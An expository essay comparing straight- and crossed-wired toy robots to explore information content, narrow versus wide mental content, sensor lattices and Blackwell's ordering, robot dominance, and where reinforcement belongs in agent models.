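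Both light-seeking robots meet all the conditions. Each has a pointed sensor, because it gives L for only one direction of the light. No action takes two different directions to the same one. Both robots could therefore build an exact model of the four directions, and their models would be the same. In this model, a left turn from the state that gives L leads to one of the two states that give E. In that state, the light is ahead of the straight robot but behind the crossed robot.

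## Does the same internal state carry the same information under different input functions?

A designer who knows the wiring can distinguish the straight and crossed robots by what the states of their models stand for, even when both robots have built the same model of their world. This requires an account of how a stored value relates to the world.

### Stored sentences and correlations

In the mid-1980s, AI researchers usually said a machine knew a fact if it stored a sentence stating that fact in a formal language with a fixed interpretation, or could derive such a sentence from others. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, calls this the interpreted-symbolic-structure approach. He contrasts it with situated-automata theory, which analyses knowledge as a relation between the states of a machine and its environment over time.

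Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, give the definition. A machine variable x carries the information that p in world state s if p is true in every world state in which x has the same value as in s. ("World state" here has to include the machine as well as its surroundings, or x wouldn't have a value in it.)

We can apply this to the robots by giving each a memory cell that stores the input from the previous cycle. Both still drive using the three-line program, which ignores the cell.

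| Cell holds | Straight robot: light one cycle ago | Straight robot: light now | Crossed robot: light one cycle ago | Crossed robot: light now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | right | ahead | left | behind |
| L | left | ahead | right | behind |
| E | ahead or behind | unchanged | ahead or behind | unchanged |

So a stored R carries the information that the light was on the right in the straight robot, and that it was on the left in the crossed robot. If the designer instead reads R as the sentence "the light was on the right", both robots store the same sentence, but it is false in the crossed robot.

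The information about where the light is now also depends on the program. When the straight robot has R stored, the light is ahead of it only because the robot has just turned right. Kaelbling and Rosenschein make the general point that the information in a state depends on constraints on the rest of the system, including the part that selects actions.

The difference remains when the robots' whole histories match. Suppose both run the one-bit program, which turns left if the first input is E, and the light starts behind the straight robot and ahead of the crossed robot. Both robots receive E, turn left and receive L, and their memories agree throughout. But a stored E and a current input of L together carry the information that the light started behind the robot if it is straight, and ahead of it if it is crossed. Neither robot can discover this from its history, but a designer can work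 it out from the wiring diagram.

### Why the information is always true

No variable can carry false information under this definition. The actual world state is one of the states in which x has its current value, so anything true in all of those states is true in the actual one.

Other properties follow almost as easily. If x carries p and the information that p implies q, then x carries q. Whether x carries p depends only on x's value, so x also carries the information about whether it carries p. Logicians call this set of properties the modal logic S5. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) point out in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* that a machine can satisfy S5 without storing any formulas.

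This is a generous notion of knowledge, since a bit that carries some information also carries all its logical consequences. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call it "external". Designers use it to reason about the system, but the machine can't answer questions based on it. The straight robot's cell carries "the light was on the right", but nothing in the robot could report this.

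The definition also depends on which world states count as possible. Suppose the light never starts behind either robot, and both run the three-line program. The straight robot turns toward any light at its side, so the light is never behind it, and the input E now carries "the light is ahead". The crossed robot turns away from any light at its side, so E still carries only "ahead or behind". E therefore carries more information in the straight robot, even though both robots have the same sensor partition and their wiring treats E identically.

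Suppose the factory crosses the wires in some robots, and the designer counts both wirings as possible. An input of R then carries only the weaker proposition that either the wires are straight and the light is on the right, or they are crossed and the light is on the left. R carries this same proposition in every robot from the factory. The designer can therefore use what R carries to distinguish a robot with straight wires from one with crossed wires only by holding each robot's own wiring fixed.

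Even the logic can change with the assumptions about what is possible. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, Alice doesn't know whether p is true, but she is sure that if p is true, Bob knows it, and that if p is false, he doesn't know that it is. This is consistent with S5. But suppose that Alice and Bob first observe an unchanging world, then exchange only honest messages, and never forget anything. If p were false, Bob could tell Alice that he doesn't know p. She would then know that p was false, although neither had any evidence of this beforehand. That is impossible under these assumptions, so p must be true. Since Alice's information supports this argument, she would know p after all.

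Now let p be "the line between us works". Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it. Bob knows p, while Alice doesn't know whether her message arrived, so the supposedly impossible state occurs. The earlier argument fails because Bob couldn't send his message over a broken line.

### Compiling information into a circuit

Situated-automata theory had a practical purpose, because deriving facts from stored sentences can take too long for a robot that has to react at once. If only the correlation between the robot's internal state and its environment matters, the designer can do all the reasoning in advance and give the robot a circuit that preserves that correlation.

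Rosenschein and Kaelbling include a July 1989 paper by Rosenschein that explains how. The designer specifies what each input y is meant to say about the world, in(y), and what each stored value v is meant to say, mean(v). The designer also needs a proposition p₀ that is true at the start, and a function next(p) that gives the strongest proposition guaranteed to hold one step after p does. Finally, rep(p) chooses a stored value whose meaning follows from p. Together these determine the machine:

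v(0) = rep(p₀) and v(t+1) = rep(next(in(y(t)) and mean(v(t)))).

Rosenschein proves by induction that if the inputs are always true, the stored values are too. The first stored value is true because its meaning follows from p₀. If the current input and stored value are both true, *next* gives a proposition that is true one step later. The new stored value is then true because its meaning follows from that proposition.

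RULER, a compiler he built on this plan, takes rules in a language resembling Prolog, carries out the proofs and produces the circuit. The web page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* (1994) quotes an example of Kaelbling's. The programmer specifies that a certain input bit is on only when it is raining, that rain makes the ground wet, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The programmer then asks for an output bit that is on only when the ground is wet. If another input indicates sunshine, the circuit needs only one stored bit, which rain turns on and sunshine turns off. When the bit is off, the ground could be wet or dry.

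The circuit updates in constant time, however long the proofs took. Stopping the compiler early still gives a correct circuit, though its states may carry less information than they could have. RULER handled several small object-tracking examples. According to the 1994 page, researchers did not yet understand the approach's theoretical limits well.

The proof assumes that the inputs mean what the designer says they mean. A designer who enters "R means the light is on the right" gets the same circuit whichever way a technician later connects the wires. If the technician crosses the wires, the assumption is false and the proof doesn't apply to the robot.

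### When the correlation is only probable

Real sensors misfire, but the definition does not allow for errors. If the straight robot's wires swapped their signals even once in a million cycles, an input of R would no longer carry the information that the light is on the right at all.

Rosenschein and Michal Irani, a visiting student, therefore developed a version in which a state of the machine makes a condition probable instead of certain. This makes it harder to design the parts of a machine separately. In the original theory, adding a second variable never removes information. If one variable carries p and another carries q, the pair carries both, so engineers can design components separately and then join them. This doesn't hold in the probabilistic version, because a condition can be very likely given the state of one component and very unlikely given the states of the others.

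For example, suppose the light is ahead with probability 0.9 and behind with probability 0.1. The robot receives E, which leaves these probabilities unchanged. Now add a heat sensor on the robot's back, which comes on 90% of the time when the light is behind and 5% of the time when it is ahead. If it comes on, the probability that the light is ahead falls to

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.33.

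A module that relied only on E would go on treating "ahead" as a safe bet.

Rosenschein and Irani's remedy was to use what they called stable probabilities, where the designer asserts bounds on the probability of a proposition given partial information about the agent's state. In this example, "at least 0.33" holds whether or not the heat sensor is on, but it is a much weaker statement than "at least 0.9", which doesn't hold in both cases. Rosenschein and Kaelbling report that a prototype in Prolog could derive circuits from such assertions.

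### Twin Earth and Inverted Earth

Since the 1970s, philosophers of mind have debated the same question about people rather than robots. They call a mental state's content "wide" (or "broad") if it depends partly on the person's surroundings, and "narrow" if any exact duplicate of the person would share it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* describes the best-known case, which Hilary Putnam published in 1975. Twin Earth is a planet exactly like Earth, except that its lakes and taps contain a different substance, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. In 1750, before anybody knew the chemistry of water, Oscar on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth both say "Water is wet." Putnam argues that Oscar's word refers to H₂O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ, so meaning can't depend only on what is inside a person. Other philosophers soon extended the argument from words to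 thoughts. (The human body is mostly water, so Twin Oscar can't be an exact duplicate. Putnam has other examples without this flaw, such as one that exchanges aluminium and molybdenum.)

In terms of the robot example, Oscar and his twin have the same input function, which gives the same input for H₂O as for XYZ, but one twin's surroundings contain H₂O and the other's contain XYZ. Twin Earth is therefore more like the rooms in which the light never starts behind the robot than like a robot with crossed wires.

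*Inverted Earth* (Block, 1990) contains a closer parallel. On Inverted Earth every colour is swapped for its opposite, so the sky is yellow, but the people there call it "blue". Scientists drug someone from Earth, put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes and move her there. The lenses cancel the change in her surroundings, so she notices no difference. She corresponds to the crossed robot with the light on the opposite side, which receives exactly the same input as the straight robot.

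Block argues that after enough time on Inverted Earth, a traveller's experience of the sky would come to represent yellow, as it does for her neighbours, but would feel the same as before. If so, how an experience feels can't consist in what it represents. Bartlett, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, points out that Gilbert Harman invented the case in 1982 to illustrate the opposite view, that how an experience feels changes with what it represents. Harman needed the colour-inverting lenses because without them the traveller would remark on the yellow sky, and the physical change behind her remark could explain any mental difference.

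Michael Tye and William Lycan reply to Block that her memories would change too, so she wouldn't notice a change in how the sky looks. Bartlett thinks this leaves Harman's view without positive support, because the reply assumes that the feel of a memory depends on surroundings, which is part of what Tye and Lycan need to show. Bartlett's objection seems right, but it concerns how experiences feel. Only the point about what experiences represent applies to the robots, and Block and Harman agree that what the experience represents would change.

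### Does wide content explain action?

Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that psychology needs narrow content, which depends only on a person's intrinsic properties. He held that people act as they do because of the content of their beliefs and desires, and that a thing's causal powers must come from its intrinsic properties, which any duplicate shares. Lifting 100 kilograms on the Moon doesn't make an astronaut stronger than someone who can't lift it on Earth, because a fair comparison puts them in the same place. Wide content can differ between duplicates, so Fodor concluded that narrow content must cause their behavior.

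The robot example seems to support him. Both robots turn right when they receive R, although R carries the information "right" in one and "left" in the other. The signal and the program explain the turn, and it's hard to see what the information adds to the explanation.

Tyler Burge accepts that causes act locally but denies that this settles how psychologists should classify mental states. Scientists often identify causal powers relative to a normal environment. A heart and an organ that pumps waste would count as different even if a surgeon could successfully swap them. Fodor defended a weaker version of his argument in 1991, and by 1995 he no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology.

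The answer for the robots depends on what needs explaining. The signal and the program are enough to explain why each robot turned right. Explaining why the straight robot now faces the light and the crossed robot faces away from it also requires the wiring, or equivalently, what information R carries.

Under Kaelbling and Rosenschein's definition, a variable has p as a goal if it carries the information that p implies some fixed top-level goal. Suppose the top-level goal is that the light is ahead on the next cycle. In the straight robot, R carries the information that turning right now will achieve this, so turning right is one of its goals. In the crossed robot, R doesn't carry that information, and the robot turns right without having that as a goal.

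### What the two robots share

Fodor and Stephen White developed one account of narrow content, on which it is a function from environments to wide contents. The narrow content of a stored R would be the rule "with straight wires, the light was on the right; with crossed wires, it was on the left". Both robots share this rule, and each robot's wiring determines the wide content of its R.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several difficulties with treating narrow content as a rule. Ordinary words have wide content, so nobody can state a narrow content in English. A rule also isn't true or false without an environment, so it may not count as content.

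A refinement based on an idea of Robert Stalnaker's deals with the second problem. It counts a state's narrow content as true in an environment if and only if the wide content the state would have there is true there. For the robots, the narrow content is "the wires are straight and the light was on the right, or the wires are crossed and the light was on the left". A stored R carries this information when the designer counts both wirings as possible. At least in this simple case, the narrow content is the correlational information relative to a larger set of possible worlds, so Kaelbling and Rosenschein's definition can produce either wide or narrow content.

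Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argued against narrow content in 2018. They claim that it can settle whether thoughts are true only if it depends on parameters that content shouldn't have. In a variant of one of their examples, two duplicates sit in identical offices, one in room 250 and the other in room 251, and each thinks "I am in room 250." Only the first is right. If their thoughts have the same content, that content can be true or false only relative to a person. Other cases require a time as well. For the robots, the extra parameter would be the wiring.

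Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, summarize the thesis of the book *Narrow Content* as follows: every version of the internalist view is either false or uninteresting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes externalism, the view that content depends on surroundings, as more popular, but adds that the versions of narrow content defended by David Chalmers, Gabriel Segal and others may escape the usual objections.

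### Can a robot be wrong?

The crossed robot turns away from the light and keeps going, and most people would say that it has made a mistake. If information is always true, it's hard to say what the mistake is, because the robot's R correctly carries "the light is on the left". Adding occasional faults doesn't help, because they only reduce what R carries. In the probabilistic version, R can make "right" likely when the light is in fact on the left, but if the robot's wires are always crossed, R makes "left" certain.

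One reply can draw on Rosenschein's 1989 paper, which distinguishes what the designer intends a value to mean from what the value actually correlates with. If the crossed robot was built from the straight robot's blueprint, its R was intended to correlate with a light on the right but actually correlates with a light on the left.

Fred Dretske's account of experience does something similar for animals. As Bartlett explains, Dretske holds that an experience represents whatever it indicates when the sensory system is working as natural selection designed it to work. Moving to Inverted Earth doesn't change the world in which human eyes evolved, so on his view the traveller's experience still represents a blue sky, and she is wrong about the sky's colour for as long as she stays.

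Both replies depend on the robot's history. Suppose one engineer crosses a robot's wires by accident, and another builds an identical robot deliberately, so that it will avoid light. When the light is on the left, the first robot's R is false and the second's is true, although the two machines have the same parts, program and surroundings. Relying on history is acceptable for assigning blame for a fault, but it means that even someone who knew everything about a robot and its room couldn't tell from that alone what its memory represents.

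Daniel Dennett proposes, without appealing to origins, that an agent's narrow content is the set of environments to which it is ideally suited. Given a standard of success such as the robots' reinforcement function, the three-line program suits straight wiring, so R would mean "the light is on the right" in both robots, and the crossed robot would be wrong. But the program is also best suited to rooms where the light never starts behind the robot, and it would be strange to conclude that a robot with three lines of code represents the light as never starting there.

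## When is one way of receiving inputs better than another?

Anyone who knows the wiring can infer the light's direction from an input of R equally well in the straight and crossed robots. But if the light is equally likely to start in any direction, then with the same three-line program the straight robot averages 0.5 per cycle in the long run and the crossed robot averages −0.5. Any ranking of sensors therefore has to specify whether the program can change with them.

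### Finer and coarser sensors

A sensor I refines another sensor I′ if some function g computes the second sensor's input from the first's:

I′(s) = g(I(s)) for every state s.

In terms of sensor partitions, every class of I then lies inside a class of I′. For example, a four-way sensor that outputs F, L, B or R when a light is ahead, left, behind or right refines the straight robot's sensor. The function g turns F and B into E and leaves L and R unchanged.

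A designer who is free to choose the program can do at least as well with the finer sensor. Take any behaviour B′ written for I′, and define a behaviour for I by

B(y(0), …, y(t)) = B′(g(y(0)), …, g(y(t))).

If the two agents' worlds start in the same state, the agents take the same action and collect the same reinforcement on every cycle, by the same induction as for relabelling. The best program for I is at least as good as this one, which needs no extra memory because the agent can apply g to each input as it arrives. The argument only works in one direction because g, unlike a relabelling, may merge inputs.

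If the program is fixed, the guarantee no longer holds, and a coarser sensor can do better. Suppose someone cuts the crossed robot's sensor wires, so that it always receives E. This is the coarsest possible sensor, because every sensor refines a constant one. But the robot now drives forward wherever the light is, and its average rises from −0.5 to 0. The table also includes an "ahead detector", which gives E if the light is ahead and L otherwise. The table's last column allows any deterministic program without memory.

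| Sensor | Inputs for ahead, left, behind, right | Average with the three-line program | Average with the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | E, L, E, R | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| crossed | E, R, E, L | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| wires cut | E, E, E, E | 0 | 0 |
| ahead detector | E, L, L, L | 1 | 1 |

The ahead detector has only two different inputs, but it does better than the straight sensor, because the robot turns left until the light is ahead and then drives forward. This doesn't contradict the proof, since neither sensor refines the other.

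### The sensor lattice

LaValle's 2009 tutorial *Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces* uses refinement to compare sensors in general. In it, one sensor dominates another if the first sensor's partition refines the second's, which means the first can simulate the second by applying the function g to its own output. For instance, a sensor that measures the distance to the wall in every direction dominates one that reports only where the distance jumps. LaValle adds that g may be impractical to compute, so a dominant sensor isn't always a usable substitute.

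Two sensors with the same partition dominate each other, and LaValle counts them as equivalent. If we ignore labels, a sensor is a partition of the set of states. A set of four states has 15 partitions, so the robots' world has 15 distinct sensors. They form a lattice, an order in which any two sensors have a coarsest sensor that refines both and a finest sensor that both refine.

Using two sensors together gives the coarsest sensor that refines both. A robot with both the straight sensor and the ahead detector could tell all four directions apart. The only sensor that both refine is the constant one, because the straight sensor merges ahead with behind, and the ahead detector merges behind with left and right. A sensor coarser than both therefore has to merge all four directions.

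The next table groups the 15 partitions by number of classes and shows how many in each group allow some deterministic program to bring the light ahead and keep it there from every starting direction.

| Classes | Partitions | Enough without memory | Enough with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 13 |

Without memory, the robot needs "ahead" in a class of its own. It has to drive forward when the light is ahead, so it would also drive forward in any other state that gave the same input, and would get stuck there. With memory, only two partitions fail: the one that puts every state in a single class, and the one with classes {ahead, behind} and {left, right}. In both, moving the light to the opposite side leaves every input unchanged. With any other partition, a robot that knows its wiring can work out the direction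 of the light by turning.

The straight and crossed sensors occupy the same place in the lattice, although the three-line program produces opposite results with them. Treating them as equivalent is reasonable for a designer choosing parts, who can edit the program to suit the sensor, but it is a poor guide for a technician who has to install a sensor in a finished robot.

### The least sensor for a task

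The ahead detector is the coarsest sensor that lets the robot succeed without memory. If the robot must also find the light in as few turns as possible, the sensor has to separate "ahead", "left" and "right". It can merge "behind" with either "left" or "right", because a robot with the light behind it needs two turns to face the light whichever way it turns. The designer therefore has two equally coarse choices.

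Michael Erdmann's method for designing action-based sensors starts from a plan. The designer uses the plan to derive a progress measure, a number for each state that falls as the plan proceeds and reaches zero at the goal. The designer then marks the states from which each action makes progress. The sensor only has to report an action that makes progress from the current state. With the fastest plan, the measure is 0 for ahead, 1 for left and right, and 2 for behind. Turning left makes progress from left and behind, and turning right makes progress from right and behind, so the sensor can report either turn when the state is "behind".

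*Every Action-Based Sensor* (McFassel and Shell, 2020) shows that this method misses some sensors because Erdmann builds his plans backward from the goal, which yields the fastest plan. The method would miss the ahead detector, which belongs to the slower plan of always turning left. The measure for that plan is 0 for ahead, 1 for left, 2 for behind and 3 for right.

Some successful plans have no progress measure. Suppose the robot picks a direction at random and keeps turning that way until the light is ahead. If it turns left, a light on the right moves behind it, then to its left, then ahead. If it turns right, a light on the left moves behind it, then to its right, then ahead. The measure would have to be higher when the light is on the right than when it is on the left, and also the reverse. McFassel and Shell call this conflict a crossover, and prove that a plan has a progress measure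 exactly when it has no crossovers. They split a plan that has crossovers into several that have none. Each of these leads to its own sensors, so the task may have no single canonical sensor.

### Sensors with noise

*Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* (Zhang and Shell, 2021) models a noisy sensor as a cover, a collection of sets that together include every state, because noise can make the sensor's preimages overlap. If a robot must be certain of reaching its goal, its plan must work for every reading it might receive. A sensor that sometimes identifies the state exactly, but otherwise gives only a large set of possible states, therefore offers no stronger guarantee than one that always gives the large set.

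Zhang and Shell also point out an exception to the rule that finer sensors are never worse. Some tasks require that the robot, or someone watching it, not learn certain things. A home-monitoring robot might have to detect a fall without being able to identify the person who fell. The proof above relies on the program's ability to ignore extra detail, which doesn't help if merely receiving that detail violates the task's requirements.

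If good average results are enough, the probabilities of the readings matter too. The statistician David Blackwell worked out how to compare sensors in this case in 1951 and 1953. He called a source of readings an experiment. An experiment σ gives the probability σ(y | s) of each reading y in each state s. Another experiment σ′ is a garbling of σ if one can produce its readings by adding noise to σ's readings, without any further information about the state:

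σ′(y′ | s) = Σ K(y′ | y) σ(y | s),

where the sum runs over all readings y. K is a table of probabilities that has to be the same for every state, and it plays the role of g. For sensors without noise, garbling reduces to refinement.

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives his theorem as the equivalence of three conditions:

- σ′ is a garbling of σ.
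- Every decision strategy that is achievable with σ′ is also achievable with σ.
- Every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with σ as with σ′, whatever their prior probabilities and whatever is at stake.

The first condition implies the others because someone who has σ can add the noise themselves, by randomizing according to K, and then act as they would have with σ′.

More surprisingly, the converse also holds. If σ is at least as useful as σ′ for every possible decision, σ′ must be σ with noise added. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short proof. A strategy here specifies the probability of each action in each state, and the strategies achievable with σ form a convex set. Let the available actions be announcements of σ′'s possible readings. If σ′ isn't a garbling of σ, the strategy of announcing σ′'s actual reading lies outside this set. By the separating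 hyperplane theorem, there are numbers v(s, y) whose total, weighted by the strategy's probabilities, is higher for this strategy than for any in the set. Using v(s, y), adjusted for the prior, as the payoff for announcing y in state s gives a decision for which σ′ is strictly better.

For example, suppose the light is equally likely to be ahead or behind, and one sensor reports its direction with 90% accuracy and another with 75%. Flipping the 90% sensor's reading with probability 0.1875 reproduces the 75% sensor, since 0.9 × 0.8125 + 0.1 × 0.1875 = 0.75. The 90% sensor must therefore be at least as good for every decision. If going forward earns +1 when the light is ahead and −1 when it is behind, and turning earns 0, the robot should go forward only when the reading is "ahead". Its expected payoff is then 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 with the 90% sensor and 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.25 with the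 75% sensor.

A yes-or-no sensor that is right 10% of the time is as good as one that is right 90% of the time, because reversing every reading turns either into the other. For the same reason, Blackwell's comparison ranks a sensor with crossed wires equal to the same sensor with straight wires.

Many pairs can't be ranked. Consider two sensors with opposite faults:

| Sensor | Chance of reading "ahead" if the light is ahead | Chance of reading "ahead" if the light is behind |
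|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0 |

P is always right when it reads "behind", and Q is always right when it reads "ahead". Which one is more useful depends on how bad it is to drive away from the light. If the payoffs are the same as in the previous example, except that the robot loses 0.5 instead of 1 by going forward with the light behind, its best expected payoff is 0.375 with P and 0.25 with Q. If the loss is 3, P is useless, because going forward is too risky even after it reads "ahead", while Q still gives 0.25. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) concludes more generally that if two decisions favour opposite sensors, neither sensor is a garbling of the other.

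When Blackwell's order fails to hold between two sensors, statisticians can still measure how far it fails by how closely one sensor can imitate the other. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) describes this measure, called Le Cam's deficiency. The best imitation of Q using P reads "ahead" a third of the time when P reads "ahead", and never otherwise. It therefore reads "ahead" with probability 1/3 if the light is ahead and 1/6 if the light is behind. Q's probabilities are 1/2 and 0, so the imitation is off by 1/6 in both cases.

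Another response is to use a looser order. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's order "quite demanding" and proposes one based on a relaxed kind of garbling. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) gives an example of two experiments that its weaker order ranks and Blackwell's doesn't. But under a looser order, the higher-ranked sensor may be worse for some decisions.

### Comparing whole robots

Robots differ in their motors as well as their sensors, and a weak sensor may be enough for a robot that can move in the right ways. *On Comparing the Power of Robots* (O'Kane and LaValle, 2006) defines a dominance relation between whole robots, inspired by how computer scientists compare abstract computing machines.

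Two robots with different equipment have different kinds of history, so O'Kane and LaValle map both kinds into a shared information space suited to the task. If a robot's task is to find its position on a map, a point in this space could be the set of positions where it might still be. O'Kane and LaValle also need a preference relation on the space, which for this task could favour smaller sets.

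Suppose robot 2's information is at least as good as robot 1's, and robot 1 then takes an action. Robot 2 dominates robot 1 if, whatever that action is, robot 2 has a policy that makes its information at least as good as robot 1's new information after a finite number of steps. Robot 2 may need more steps than robot 1, so dominance ignores speed. The designer is also free to choose robot 2's policy. The straight and crossed robots therefore dominate each other, as long as the mapping interprets each robot's history according to its own wiring.

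The result is a partial order, so some pairs of robots can't be ranked. *Information Requirements of Collision-Based Micromanipulation* (Nilles, Pervan and colleagues, 2020) restates three of its properties. Adding equipment never makes a robot weaker. A robot that dominates another gains nothing from adding the other's equipment. And if one robot dominates another, it still does after both get the same new equipment.

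O'Kane and LaValle's main example is localisation, in which a robot has a complete map of a polygonal room without interior obstacles but doesn't know its position or heading. In *A Theory for Comparing Robot Systems*, O'Kane (2007) gives localisation algorithms for a robot with angular and linear odometers, which measure how far it has turned and travelled, and for a robot with a compass and a contact sensor. He proves that none exists for a robot with an angular odometer and a contact sensor.

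A compass can do the work of an angular odometer, because the difference between two headings is the angle turned. The third robot can't make up for its lack of a compass, since it would then be able to localise itself as the second does. By combining these three results with the dominance relation, O'Kane determines which of 15 robot models can do the task. (These have nothing to do with the 15 partitions.)

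More equipment doesn't always help. Nilles and colleagues compare four designs for a tiny robot that has to push a cart along a corridor by bouncing off the walls and the cart:

| Robot | Equipment | Starting positions from which it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | knows where it and the cart are, and can move anywhere | all |
| 1 | can turn, drive to an obstacle or drive a set distance; has a range sensor and detectors for both ends of the cart | all |
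| 2 | can turn or drive to an obstacle; has a range sensor and a detector for one end | only to the left of the cart |
| 3 | can turn or drive to an obstacle; has a detector for one end | only if already in the right bouncing cycle |

The shared information space is a count of completed bouncing cycles, and each cycle nudges the cart. Robot 1 dominates robot 2, which dominates robot 3. Robots 0 and 1 are equivalent because both can always nudge the cart as many times as necessary. This equivalence holds only for this task, and robot 0's extra abilities could matter if the task were to reach a specific point in the corridor.

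Bruce Donald began this line of research in the 1990s with what he called information invariants. He measured the information a task requires by asking how much internal state a robot must keep, how many robots must cooperate, how much they must communicate, and how they can use changes to the environment. *Information Invariants for Distributed Manipulation* (Donald et al., 1997) applies his method to teams of mobile robots pushing large, heavy objects, and shows that the robots can do this without explicit communication.

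Donald's method also measures how much extra wiring one system would need to match another. *Using Information Invariants to Compare Swarm Algorithms and General Multi-Robot Algorithms* (2018) explains that he draws a system as a graph, with components as points and connections as lines. One system is "k-wire reducible" to another if the second can do the first's job with k added communication links. This gives the size of the gap between two systems, whereas O'Kane and LaValle's relation shows only which system is better.

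### The smallest sufficient internal system

These comparisons vary the equipment and let the designer choose the program. Sakcak and colleagues (2023) instead fix the sensors and motors, and ask how little the robot needs to store.

They begin with the complete history of actions and readings, and group histories by labelling them. A labelling is sufficient if the current label, next action and next reading always determine the next label. The robot can then store the label and discard the history.

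In their example, red and green gates divide a ring-shaped room into regions, each bordered by one gate of each colour. An observer receives only the colour of each gate a robot crosses, and has to report whether the robot has always gone the same way round. The colours alternate unless the robot turns back and crosses the same gate twice in a row.

The task uses only two labels, "consistent so far" and "not consistent", but the current label isn't sufficient to determine the next one. The histories red–green and red–green–red are both consistent so far, but if the next gate is green, only the first becomes inconsistent. So the observer must also remember the last colour. The smallest sufficient system has four states: nothing crossed yet, last gate red, last gate green, and not consistent.

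For a task like this, where the observer only watches, the smallest sufficient refinement of the task's labels is unique up to relabelling. It doesn't always greatly reduce how much a system has to track. In another example, a robot has to find its position in an L-shaped corridor of unknown dimensions, using a sensor that reports only whether something blocked its latest move. The smallest sufficient system for this task has to track the whole set of situations that are still possible.

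When the robot has to act, each policy has a unique smallest system, but the task does not. Suppose the robot in the ring-shaped room can choose to pass only through red gates or only through green ones, and has to keep going the same way round. It can do this by always choosing the colour it didn't cross last. The smallest system for this policy has three states, because the robot never reaches the "not consistent" state.

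Other tasks have several equally good policies. If the straight robot's first input is E, it can check whether the light is behind it by turning left or by turning right. Each choice has its own smallest internal system. The two systems are the same size, but they produce different actions after the same history, so neither is a relabelling of the other.

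## Does reinforcement belong to the agent, to its input or to the world?

The averages that ranked the robots' sensors came from the reinforcement function R, but the three-line program never receives R. A designer calculates it from the direction of the light. A learning robot does receive a number from R on every cycle, so R is then both a measure of how well the robot is doing and a signal to the robot. Authors disagree about where to put R partly because they have different uses in mind.

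### Three places to put it

Kaelbling's 1989 notation puts the reinforcement function R in the agent's tuple, beside the input function I. Both are functions of the state of the world, and they differ mainly in how a learning program uses their outputs.

Hutter treats reward as part of the agent's input. On every cycle the environment writes an input with two parts, a regular part o and a reward r, and the agent is only the policy that reads them. His reason is practical, since people will eventually be the environment that the agent communicates with, and they want to dictate what counts as good.

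Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, consider this picture seriously misleading for animals, whose reward signals come from inside the body, for example from the dopamine system. They divide the environment into an external environment, which is the ordinary one, and an internal environment, which is everything in the animal except the learning agent, including a "critic" that computes the reward. The learning agent and its internal environment together make up the "organism". On this view, all rewards are internal to the organism but still reach the learning agent from outside.

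| Placement | Two agents that differ only in R |
|---|---|
| in the agent's tuple (Kaelbling) | two agents in one world |
| in the input (Hutter) | one agent in two environments |
| in the internal environment (Singh, Lewis and Barto) | one learning agent inside two organisms |

As with the input function, the choice doesn't change what any machine does. But the third placement has the advantage of separating R's two roles. Singh, Lewis and Barto score an organism with a fitness function that the learning agent never receives, then search for the reward function that leads to the highest fitness.

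In one of their experiments, an agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't raise its fitness, but it can't eat while thirsty. They ran the same learning algorithm, Q-learning, with 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst, tuning its learning and exploration rates for each. The best function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and positive rewards for not being hungry. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst, although thirst isn't part of the fitness function. So a good signal for learning may not be a good measure of success, yet Kaelbling's single R has to serve as both.

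In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) drop Hutter's original requirement that AIXI's input contain a reward. Their version of AIXI can have any of a wide class of utility functions on its whole history of actions and inputs, and the discounted sum of rewards is one of them. This makes the goal part of the agent again, but the goal still concerns what the agent receives.

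### When a difference in R affects behaviour

In the general learning loop, the reinforcement r appears only in the update rule u, so R can affect an action only by first changing the agent's memory.

Suppose two straight robots differ only in their reinforcement functions. The "plus robot" has the usual function R, and the "minus robot" has −R, which is +1 when the light is behind and −1 when it is ahead. If both run the three-line program, which ignores reinforcement, they always act alike. If the light is equally likely to start in any direction, the plus robot receives an average reinforcement of 0.5 per cycle and the minus robot −0.5, but an observer couldn't tell this from their behavior.

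Now let them learn. Each robot stores one action for each input, starting with the three-line program. Whenever an action brings negative reinforcement, the robot replaces the stored action for that input with the next one in the cycle forward, turn left, turn right, forward. The light starts on the right:

| Cycle | Plus robot: input, action | Its reinforcement | Minus robot: input, action | Its reinforcement | Change to the minus robot's program |
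|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | R, turn right | +1 | R, turn right | −1 | on R, go forward |
| 1 | E, forward | +1 | E, forward | −1 | on E, turn left |
| 2 | E, forward | +1 | E, turn left | 0 | none |
| 3 | E, forward | +1 | R, forward | 0 | none |

Their memories differ after cycle 0, but their actions match until cycle 2, when an updated entry first changes a choice. The minus robot then drives forward forever with the light on its right. It receives 0 on every cycle, so it never changes its program again and never discovers that it could get +1 by putting the light behind it. (This is a poor learning rule, but a short one.)

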